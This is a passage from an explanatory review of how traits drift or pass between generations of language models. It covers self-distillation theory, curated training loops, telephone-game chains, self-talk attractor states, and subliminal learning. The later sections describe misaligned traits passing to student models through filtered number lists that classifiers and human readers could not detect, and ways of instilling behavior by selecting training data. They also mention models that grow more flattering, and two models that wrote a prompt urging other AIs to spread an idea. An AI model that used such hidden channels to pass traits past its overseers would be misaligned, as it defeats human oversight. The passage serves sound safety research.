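*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) reaches a related result without sampling. In self-distillation, a teacher's predictions become the training targets for a student of the same design. The paper models this as curve fitting, where the first learner finds the smoothest curve that stays within a fixed average error of the data points. Each later learner fits the previous learner's curve at the same points.

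Any such curve is a weighted sum of component shapes, known as basis functions. Each component has a number d, which is larger for components that the smoothness rule penalizes less. One round of fitting multiplies a component's weight by

d/(c + d),

where c is positive and depends on how much smoothing that round needs. The factor is always below 1, so every component shrinks, but those with small d shrink faster. If c stayed at 1, a component with d = 9 would retain 59% of its weight after five rounds, while one with d = 1 would retain 3%. The first would have gone from equal weight to 19 times the weight of the second. In the real process c changes from round to round, but Mobahi and colleagues prove that the ratio still grows at least geometrically until the curve collapses. Eventually the targets become so small that a flat line at zero is within the permitted error, and every later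 round returns that line.

They illustrate this with eleven noisy points from a sine wave. Early rounds remove noise and improve the fit, later rounds flatten the wave itself, and after four fits the solution collapses. In their tests of image-recognition networks, which ran for more than ten rounds, accuracy on the original training labels fell, while accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined.

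In Bayesian terms, the smoothness rule acts as a prior whose single most probable curve is the flat line. The chain ends there because only the prior adds information after the first round. For language models, the theorem suggests that the simple part of a trait could outlast its details. For example, a student might keep a general tendency to flatter after losing the teacher's finer distinctions about when to do it. This is a conjecture, since the proof covers curve fitting with squared errors and extends at best to very wide networks. Language-model students also usually learn from sampled text, which adds chance variation at every step.

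### When people choose which outputs to keep

The mathematical models so far assume that learners train on whatever their teachers produce. In practice, developers and users usually choose which outputs become training data, and their choices can favor one trait over another even if students copy perfectly.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model a person who sees several outputs and picks one, as users of image generators do. The chance of picking output x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a reward, a number for how much the person likes it. The next model trains only on the picks. If the person chooses among very many outputs each time, the probability of x in the next model is

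p_next(x) = p(x) e^r(x) / average of e^r.

Outputs with higher reward become more common, and the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in every generation until all outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the trained model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model did. In this mathematical model, selection cannot create a behavior that the original model never showed. It also does not act on traits that don't affect the reward, so two lineages can differ permanently in those traits.

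A small preference is enough. Suppose that people compare two answers at a time and prefer the one with a lighthouse in 60% of the pairs where only one has it. If p is the current share of lighthouse answers and the student copies the chosen answers exactly, the next share is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

Starting from 10%, the habit reaches 43% after ten generations and 90% after 22.

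Ferbach and colleagues also connect these loops to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high ratings while penalizing departures from the original model. When people choose from a very large number of outputs, t generations of picking are equivalent to one round of RLHF with the penalty's weight set to 1/t. People who share their favorite outputs can therefore affect later models much as deliberate preference training does, with a weaker penalty each generation.

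Selection can also spread traits that nobody chose. Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 small images per round and kept 2,500, favoring those that an image classifier labeled with high confidence. They did not select for any type of image, but the ten types became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the training images were real photographs, the types stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose only for a while. The goblins in OpenAI's models may have spread in a similar way, through a reward for playfulness.

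*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to people with different and inconsistent tastes. Loops without a fixed source of data still converge, but a small change in the reward can alter the end point completely. In the lighthouse example, lowering the preference for lighthouses from 51% to 49% changes the final model from one that always mentions them to one that never does. Mixing in enough data from a fixed source removes this sensitivity. When people choose between two answers, the proof requires the fixed source to supply more than half of the data. If the original model supplied 60% of the data, the 60% preference for lighthouses would raise the lighthouse rate only from 10% to about 11%.

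A model's owner and the public may also want different outputs. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a loop in which the owner selects outputs for training and the public then selects among the new model's outputs. If some outputs are favorites of both sides, only those survive. Otherwise, the owner determines which outputs survive, and the public can choose only among them. Whenever the two sides' favorites differ, no such loop can at once preserve the favorites of each, give both equal influence, and reach the same end point from every starting model.

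In a test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the owner favored short sentences and the public favored sentences of five or six words. The average length settled at about four words. But the owner's advantage depends on how the loop works. If both sides' choices shaped the training data equally, and each side chose among very many outputs, Ferbach and colleagues' formula would multiply their preferences together. The outputs with the highest combined reward would then dominate, regardless of who chose first.

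These theories of selection assume that the student reproduces the selected data exactly, and the result changes if the student has a bias of its own. Suppose people have the same 60% preference for lighthouses, but each student also has the Beta(1, 9) prior. Ignoring chance variation, lineages with ten examples per generation settle at about 12% lighthouses, while those with 990 settle at about 95%. The prior undoes nearly all the effect of selection when data is scarce, but the preference outweighs it when data is plentiful. This is the biologists' point about accurate copying, since the size of the training set determines how accurately each student copies.

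### Where neural networks break the assumptions

Training a neural network is not Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner gains nothing from rereading the same answers, but a second pass over them usually moves a network further toward its teacher. The size of each training step also matters, so two students can retain different amounts from identical data. Griffiths and Kalish defend the Bayesian description as an account of the problem learners solve, not of how they solve it. On their view, the prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to learn, including experience from other domains. For a language model, that would include its pretraining text, design and training settings. A prior this broad can explain almost any result after the fact, so a fair test has to measure it in one experiment and use it to predict the results of another.

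The proof also requires every learner to have the same prior. Restarted lineages with an unchanged training procedure come closest to meeting this requirement, but companies regularly switch to new base models. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that the stronger biases prevail when learners with different biases share a chain, and credits this result to Navarro, who wrote *When extremists win* with Perfors. For example, learners with the Beta(1, 9) prior could alternate with learners whose prior averages 90% and weighs as much as 90 answers. With 90 examples per generation, the expected rate eventually alternates between 75% and 83%, closer to the stronger prior's average of 90% than to the midpoint of 50%.

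Continued lineages depart from the assumption in another way. Suppose each Bayesian learner passed on its whole posterior as the next learner's prior. With ten examples per generation, a lineage that started from a 90% teacher would fall to an expected 50% in the first generation and then stay there on average instead of continuing down to 10%, because no later learner would bring back the original prior. The prediction of convergence to the base model's leanings therefore applies to restarted lineages, and continued ones can settle elsewhere.

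The theory also assumes that each learner has a correct model of how its data were produced. A student trained on filtered answers doesn't account for the filter, so it learns the filter's choices as part of the teacher's behavior. The same problem arises when developers reduce the randomness of the teacher's output, a common practice that makes its most frequent answers even more frequent. The proof also assumes that each learner has one teacher. Griffiths and Kalish extend the result to large populations in which each learner learns from one randomly chosen member, but a model trained on web text learns from many models at once.

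The Bayesian models conflict most sharply with experiments when the training data have no visible connection to a trait. A Bayesian learner that considers number sequences irrelevant to owls would learn nothing about owls from them and would return to its prior in a single generation. But in experiments by Cloud and colleagues, students with the same base model as their teacher picked up its preference for owls from number sequences. Cloud and colleagues' theorem about shared starting weights concerns how training changes those weights, which the Bayesian models leave out.

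## Experiments in which models pass text along without retraining

The least compute-intensive way to look for attractors involves no training. Researchers give a language model a text, pass its output to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeat this for dozens of steps. Because the weights never change, any steady drift comes from how that model processes and generates text. Psychologists have run such chains with people since 1932, and the game of telephone works the same way.

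### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, starting from 20 human-written texts (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments). They used six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Every copy of the model in a chain got the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Software scored each version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty (roughly, the years of schooling a reader needs) and length.

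One starting text was an angry message to a former friend about service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended a friendship over the same quarrel, but more politely. After 50 rounds of writing a new text inspired by the last, it had become a reflection on authentic connection and gratitude. The chain of continuations ended in a loving farewell to a friend who had died.

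To measure this kind of drift, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's final score against its initial score and fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial.

If every further 50 steps changed the scores by the same rule, they would approach I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's *position*. Its *strength* is 1 − s. A strength of 1 means the starting text makes no difference to the final score, and a strength of 0 means differences between starting texts never shrink.

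Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1, and its line has I = 0.3 and s = 0.25. The attractor is then at 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, with a strength of 0.75. The table tracks the positivity of a hostile text and a cheerful one.

| Steps | Hostile text | Cheerful text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 150 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The slope s measures retention over a whole chain. If the loss is spread evenly over 50 steps, a retention of 0.25 works out to about 0.97 per step, so an attractor that looks strong by this measure may have only a weak effect at each step. The same slope could also come from one large change at the first step followed by faithful copying. Toxicity was closer to this second pattern, since it fell almost to zero very quickly.

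All the fitted lines implied an attractor, but the strengths varied a lot. Telling models to continue a text produced stronger attractors than telling them to rephrase it, by 0.22 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% credible interval). Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, by 0.24 to 0.47. The gap between tasks may partly reflect the design, because a model that continues a text passes on only its own new words, so the original drops out. Perez and colleagues therefore also asked one model for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors were again stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length.

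Fine-tuning moved some of the attractors. Two fine-tuned models settled on shorter and more difficult texts than their pretrained versions did. Fine-tuning also seemed to strengthen the attraction toward low toxicity and weaken the attraction for difficulty. The end points therefore depend on a developer's later choices as well as on the pretraining text.

Fitting a straight line can mislead when there is more than one attractor. With both Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters. If half of all texts ended at 0.9 and half at −0.9, whatever their starting score, the fitted line would be flat, which would indicate a perfect attractor at 0 even though no text ended there. The measure is most reliable when researchers also check the distribution of final scores.

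In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield used chains of unchanged models to look for biases that people show when retelling stories. According to Perez and colleagues, the chains showed human-like biases involving gender stereotypes, threats, and social and biological information, and often favored negative over positive content. This fits the idea that models pick up shared biases from human writing. But Perez and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues that found a strong bias toward factual information, which is not typical of people. And in Perez and colleagues' own chains, freer tasks led to more positive texts than rephrasing did. Evidently, a bias in which details models keep when retelling a story need not match the tone they drift toward when writing freely.

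### Using a chain to measure a prior

If chains of Bayesian learners end at their prior, a researcher can run a chain to find the prior. Zhu and Griffiths applied this idea to language models in 2024, using *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. For example, a researcher could show a model ten coin flips and ask how often the coin lands heads. A program would then simulate ten flips of a coin with that bias and show them to a fresh copy of the model. After many rounds, the estimates would reflect what the model expects of coins before it sees any flips.

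Perez and colleagues avoid this interpretation because they doubt that language models have priors in the sense that people do. They define an attractor only as the point where a measured property of the text stops changing. This definition requires fewer assumptions, but it doesn't explain why the point lies where it does.

The interpretation also depends on how the model chooses its answers, because the theorem requires learners that sample from their posterior. When the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, is low, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. A chain could then exaggerate a slight leaning, much as a 60% prior became a 95% majority among maximizing learners. In the telephone game, Perez and colleagues varied the temperature for only one model. Higher temperatures strengthened attraction when the task was to rephrase a text or take inspiration from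 it, but not when it was to continue the text. An estimated prior would be more convincing if it stayed the same across temperatures.

### Later chains

Later experiments also found directional change, though few repeated the original measurements on new models. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes chains that translate a text from language to language. Longer chains often distorted the text more, and the amount of distortion also depended on which languages the chain used. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts limited the distortion. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) extends the chains to 100 steps and compares people who read the original texts with people who read the final versions. It concludes that the chain filters information in ways that readers may not notice or may even reward. If people prefer the filtered version, their choices would add selection to the drift.

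The wording of the instruction can also create stability. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticizes telephone experiments that tell models to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", since this may inflate how much of the meaning survives. It instead tells models simply to relay the message, as a fairer test of their own tendencies.

Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that repeated paraphrasing tends to alternate between two versions of a text instead of settling on one, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), so a researcher who looked only at every second step would see what appears to be perfect copying.

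### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known end state appeared when Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk freely, an experiment described in the model's May 2025 system card, a report on its testing. In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence, then to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained for it.

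The system card gives the figure of 90% or more only for the early talk about consciousness, and uses "most" for the spiritual themes. The figure is often misapplied. Ko and Geiping use it for the full progression into bliss, and the post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the rate at about 100%. In a separate set of automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role to perform, about 13% of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. When the copies could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual talk began. The state therefore depends partly on the experimenter keeping the conversation going.

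Later Claude models talk about other things. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of tests Anthropic published in April 2026, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Its companion page, *Section 7*, adds the result for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
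| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

For Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself rather than in bliss or strings of emoji. Whether the trait has persisted depends on how it is defined, because spiritual language has become less typical of Claude models while they still tend to return to the conversation itself as a topic.

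### Which other models have end states

Models other than Claude also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models talk to a copy of itself in five conversations of 60 messages. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the state by the halfway point and stayed in it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

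The agreement among models from four companies is weaker evidence than it seems that each arrived there independently. The prompt told each model that it was an AI agent talking to another and had "complete freedom", which invites talk about being an AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the transcripts into six phases that lead up to bliss, so a conversation that went somewhere quite different could only count as having stopped early. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also note that the models share pretraining text and, through distillation, ancestor models. Reports of Claude's bliss state had been public for months before they finished collecting data, so some of the newer models may have learned about it from the web.

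Other models drift toward different content. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations in which two copies of GPT-5.2 drifted toward designing frameworks and procedures, while Grok drifted into word salad. When the experimenter asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the copies ended up repeating the same two lines to each other about how gyms grade their routes. A prompt that banned frameworks and decision trees only delayed them, and a branching decision system had appeared by turn 22. Combining the ban with the climbing topic kept the conversation on climbing, though in a very technical style.

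Ko and Geiping measured such differences more systematically. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each message into 384 numbers that represent its content and style. After they subtracted the average for each topic, the final messages from a model's debates with itself formed a distinct cluster. For all eight models they scored, the distance to the nearest other cluster was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread within the model's own cluster.

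They then paired different models and scored how far each moved toward its partner, from 0 (it ended where it would have with a copy of itself) to 1 (it ended where its partner would have with a copy of itself). Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and Nemotron 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano scored highest, at 0.67, but had only one partner among the pairs listed. Partners of Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, and partners of several other models became more flattering. A trait can thus spread through text alone, but the paired models ended only about 24% closer together on average than the same models did when each talked to itself.

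### Why conversations end where they do

One proposed explanation for the bliss state is that small biases compound. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it with chains of AI-generated images that end in caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the argument, each copy in a conversation returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone. If every message raised the odds of a spiritual remark by 10%, a probability of 5% would grow to 48% after 30 messages and 94% after 60. This would explain why short conversations stay ordinary and why models with different biases end in different places, but not where the initial bias comes from.

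Another explanation is that long conversations between models are so unlike the training data that a model falls back on the repetitive habits it had after pretraining. The Alignment Forum post tests this on versions of Olmo from successive stages of training. Late in SFT, all five conversations ended up repeating polite assistant phrases word for word in a loop. After DPO, the conversations included programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five consisted of short, meditative messages. Post-training evidently affects how the conversations end up, which is evidence against a simple return to pretraining habits, although five conversations per version give only a rough picture.

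Topic also matters. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompts that direct a single model's attention to its own processing. Models from different families then gave similar reports of subjective experience, so a model can talk about consciousness without a partner. Two copies with no task and no user have little to discuss except themselves, which may be why they also end up talking about consciousness.

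All these accounts describe something closer to attraction than to copying, because the conversations can begin with a bare greeting, which has no spiritual content to copy. But the starting point can still matter. Ko and Geiping cite work on DeepSeek-V3 that found several distinct end states, predictable from the opening conversation.

### Texts that reproduce themselves

The replicator account depends on texts that make a model reproduce them. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) looked for such texts by repeatedly feeding a model's answer back to it as the next prompt. They counted a text as self-reproducing once it recurred at least four times at regular intervals. Qwen 1.5, with half a billion weights, produced such a text after a median of 13 steps, and the slightly larger TinyDolphin after 21. Mistral, with seven billion weights,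 took 191 steps on average and often broke out of a loop by changing a few words.

Copying did occur, but mostly of stock phrases. In one example, TinyDolphin started from random characters and was soon thanking itself and offering further help. Developers train chat models to write such phrases, so the model would probably have produced them whatever the input. Boudry's test is whether a message was new to its receiver. By that test, the prompt seems to have triggered a form the model already knew.

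Mixed populations offer somewhat better evidence for replicators. Stenzel and colleagues kept a small pool of texts and repeatedly had a randomly chosen model replace one of them, using others from the pool as context. With Qwen and TinyDolphin, the pool converged on texts that differed by about two characters, because one model added a space at the start and the other added a line break at the end. In a run with all three models, the pool began with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in several languages and ended with comments on faulty web-page code. That result is hard to predict from any obvious leaning the models share, so they may have copied and preserved an accident. To establish this, researchers would need many runs from the same starting texts. If each run preserved a different accident, copying would be the better explanation.

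Text written to spread can still fail to do so. In one conversation from the Alignment Forum post, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a color called "synchroil" and wrote a prompt in which they urged any AI that read it to pass the idea on. Several turns later, Claude pointed out that they were stuck in a pattern, and the two models gradually stopped saying much at all.

### What unchanged weights leave out

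A student in distillation learns from thousands of answers, but each copy in a telephone chain reads only one text. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, a learner that sees one answer retains about 9% of a difference, while one that sees 990 retains 99%. Chains may therefore exaggerate how fast a trained lineage would drift toward its base model's leanings. The tasks also differ, because imitating a teacher is closer to rephrasing than to free writing, and rephrasing produced the weakest attractors.

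These chains also cannot reveal anything that a student acquires only through changes to its weights, because they have no training step. They can therefore neither reproduce nor rule out the kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues found with owls and number sequences, and they cannot show whether a trait would return after a developer had trained it away.

A conversation changes a model's behavior only while the transcript remains in its context. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished dialogues before a set of harmful requests, most models that had room to improve gave noticeably more safe answers. They suggest fine-tuning a model to make such effects permanent, in which case a student model might inherit them. But fine-tuning can also move the attractors, the patterns that conversations settle into, so each generation of retrained models might drift toward a different end point.

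## Traits passed on through unrelated data

Retraining a model on another model's output can pass on a trait even when the text is unrelated to that trait, which doesn't happen in chains of models that aren't retrained. In the standard example, a teacher model's preference for owls passed to a student model trained on lists of numbers the teacher had generated.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation, to tell GPT-4.1 to love owls. They asked this teacher model to continue short lists of numbers, and a program discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it in many wordings for its favorite animal.

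Researchers compared a student model whose teacher had a favorite animal with the original model and with a control student whose teacher had none. Students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems.

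Students also picked up harmful traits from misaligned teachers, meaning teachers that gave malicious answers their developers would not want. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from one such teacher's lists, but the student still gave harmful answers. The same happened in another test, where they kept only correct and harmless-looking solutions to math problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in open models in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. In one setting, 29.55% of a student's valid answers were misaligned after training on numbers, compared with 6.45% when they penalized drift toward the trait during training.

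Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data by reading many examples and having language models classify them. They also put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without retraining. None of these methods detected the trait reliably.

### Why teacher and student need the same base model

Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are different models but did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The published paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". The numbers probably don't contain a general message about owls, because a capable model from another family should be able to learn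 that too.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about shared starting points. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher. The core of the argument is short when training minimizes squared errors. Let Δ be the small change in weights that made the teacher, and let J be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between the two changes is

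Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is a squared length, so it is never negative, whatever the training questions were about. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the training data.

In a toy model with two weights, how much of a teacher's trait a student picks up from unrelated data depends on the prompts and on the student's base model. Suppose the student and teacher start with the same weights, and the teacher's first weight, which controls a liking for owls, is then raised by 0.1. On some number prompt, the output is 0.5 times the first weight plus 2 times the second, so the teacher's output is 0.05 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that output raises both its weights, but mostly the second, so it gains only about 6% of the teacher's extra liking for owls. If training also includes a second prompt, on which the output is 0.5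 times the first weight minus 2 times the second, the student can match both outputs only if its first weight rises by the full 0.1. In a different base model, the output on the first prompt might depend on the owl weight with a factor of −0.5, and matching the same rise in output would make the student like owls less.

The theorem covers a single small training step, while real students take many steps on sampled text. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl teacher had the student's initial weights and differed only in its prompt. However, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the principle over a full training run with a small image classifier. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits even though its training data included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

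Another experiment suggests that the link between numbers and animals arises by chance from a model's particular weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The noise barely changed the model's preferences, but it made transmission from teacher to student considerably stronger.

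### Reproductions in open models

Outside researchers can no longer repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI has withdrawn fine-tuning for those models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used three small open models instead, with 10,000 number lists per teacher and five training runs. They confirmed subliminal learning in Qwen2.5, found a weaker effect in Gemma 3, and found almost none in Ministral.

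The results also varied by trait. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen student chose him as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Transmission was weaker when the teachers continued chess openings instead of number lists. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports transmission in seven more tasks, again with Qwen2.5.

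The signal in the number lists is faint. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling a biased teacher's lists from control lists, where 0.5 is chance. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected single-digit lists to carry even less information than three-digit ones, but the single-digit lists transmitted animal preferences more strongly.

Training on the lists can also disrupt how students answer. The share of Qwen's replies that properly named an animal fell from about 99% to about 50%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but mention their teacher's animal when asked for a short story or other everyday text. A study that uses only one-word questions can therefore miss much of the effect.

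### Which numbers carry the trait

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled. A model has far fewer internal dimensions than tokens, so raising the probability of one token can also raise that of an unrelated one. If "owl" is entangled with "087", a teacher that favors owls will write 087 slightly more often, and a student that learns to write 087 will also lean toward owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) explains the supporting evidence that putting "087" in a model's prompt can make it favor owls.

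To test whether entanglement is necessary, Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and students still acquired the trait. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, finds that entanglement plays a causal role in the number experiments, but not the main one. Researchers also mean different things by a link between an animal and a number. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four meanings, ranging from two tokens becoming more probable together to an internal state that controls the answer, and warns that evidence for one does not establish the others.

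Schrodi and colleagues offer a different account, based on what they call divergence tokens. At most points in a list of numbers, a teacher model that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would write the same next number. The student can learn which animal its teacher prefers only at the few points where the two would write different numbers. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded those points from the training loss, most of the transmission disappeared. This is good evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how training on a number changes a preference for an animal.

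Each example contributes very little. Liu and colleagues measured how much the trait prompt raised the probability of each response, then checked whether training on responses with larger increases moved the student further toward the trait. The correlation was only 0.05 to 0.27 for single training steps, but 0.77 to 0.85 across ten groups of responses, each used to train a separate student for 200 steps. Part of that difference is expected because averaging over a group removes noise, but the result shows that tiny effects can add up in one direction. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) similarly treats the student's task as recovering a hidden direction from noisy data, which would explain why most experiments need tens of thousands of examples.

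### What the student learns

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behavior in one direction, such as toward talking about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a trait prompt works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector.

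The teacher's vector is the average difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt. Removing this vector while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers stopped students from acquiring the trait. Adding it to a model without the prompt caused that model's students to acquire the trait. In matching tests on the student, an untrained model showed the trait when the shift caused by training was added to it, and the trained student lost over half of the trait when the shift was reversed.

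The theory also predicts which traits will transmit. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn from numbers the same preferences that a vector could produce in an untrained model, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals.

A steering vector that affects what a model says about animals also has side effects on the numbers the model writes. These effects remain in the data after filtering, and a student with the same weights can recover the vector from them. Another model's vector for the same animal has different side effects. Consistent with this, steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

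The accounts are partly compatible, since entanglement and divergence tokens describe the signal in the data and the vector describes what the student learns from it. Blank and colleagues don't claim a complete explanation. Their vectors don't account for all of the trait, and almost all their teachers got their traits from prompts rather than training.

### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

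Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction from two thin tables of numbers, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

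*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that students acquired traits best at middle LoRA ranks, and not at all with full fine-tuning. How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's usual system prompt mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers under that prompt, but in only 13% with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

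Feng and colleagues corrected Nief and colleagues' result for rank, which came from using one learning rate, the size of each training step, at every rank, even though lower ranks need larger steps. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, transmission was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning did transmit the trait with far more data. Adding new lists helped more than repeating a small set. Similarly, in the toy model, only a second, different prompt revealed the teacher's change.

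Penalties that keep a student's weights close to the original also strengthened transmission. In the Bayesian examples, a stronger prior made a student retain less of its teacher's behavior, but those priors favored a particular rate of behavior, whereas a low rank or a penalty favors simple changes to the weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the lists than memorizing many small patterns in the numbers. On this view, full fine-tuning on a small dataset lets the student memorize, and more data makes memorizing harder. Low rank is therefore one condition that favors the effect, and calling the effect an artifact is too strong.

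### Choosing data instead of writing it

A teacher can pass on a trait even if it writes none of the training data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an existing collection of preference pairs. They scored each pair by how much a trait prompt increased the teacher's relative preference for the better answer:

w = [log P(better | prompt) − log P(worse | prompt)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)].

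If the better answer is normally twice as probable as the worse one, and three times as probable with the trait prompt, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. A student was then trained on the highest-scoring pairs. In one test, the trait prompt told the teacher to answer in Spanish. The student answered in Spanish even though the collection contained none.

The proposed explanation is that a given trait prompt makes almost any answer slightly more or less probable, and thousands of small correlations in the same direction add up. Unlike the number experiments, this method worked across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that data selected this way affect different student models. Many models probably share associations in ordinary language, whereas the links between numbers and animals are specific to one set of weights.

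Selecting which random numbers a model learns from can give it a preference. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained a small Llama model on lists from a random-number generator. They calculated which numbers would push the model toward or away from elephants, then excluded the 27% that pushed it away most strongly from the training calculation. The model's rate of naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. When they instead excluded the numbers that favored elephants, the rate fell to almost zero. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model, so no particular numbers have a fixed association with elephants.

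### Students that move toward related traits

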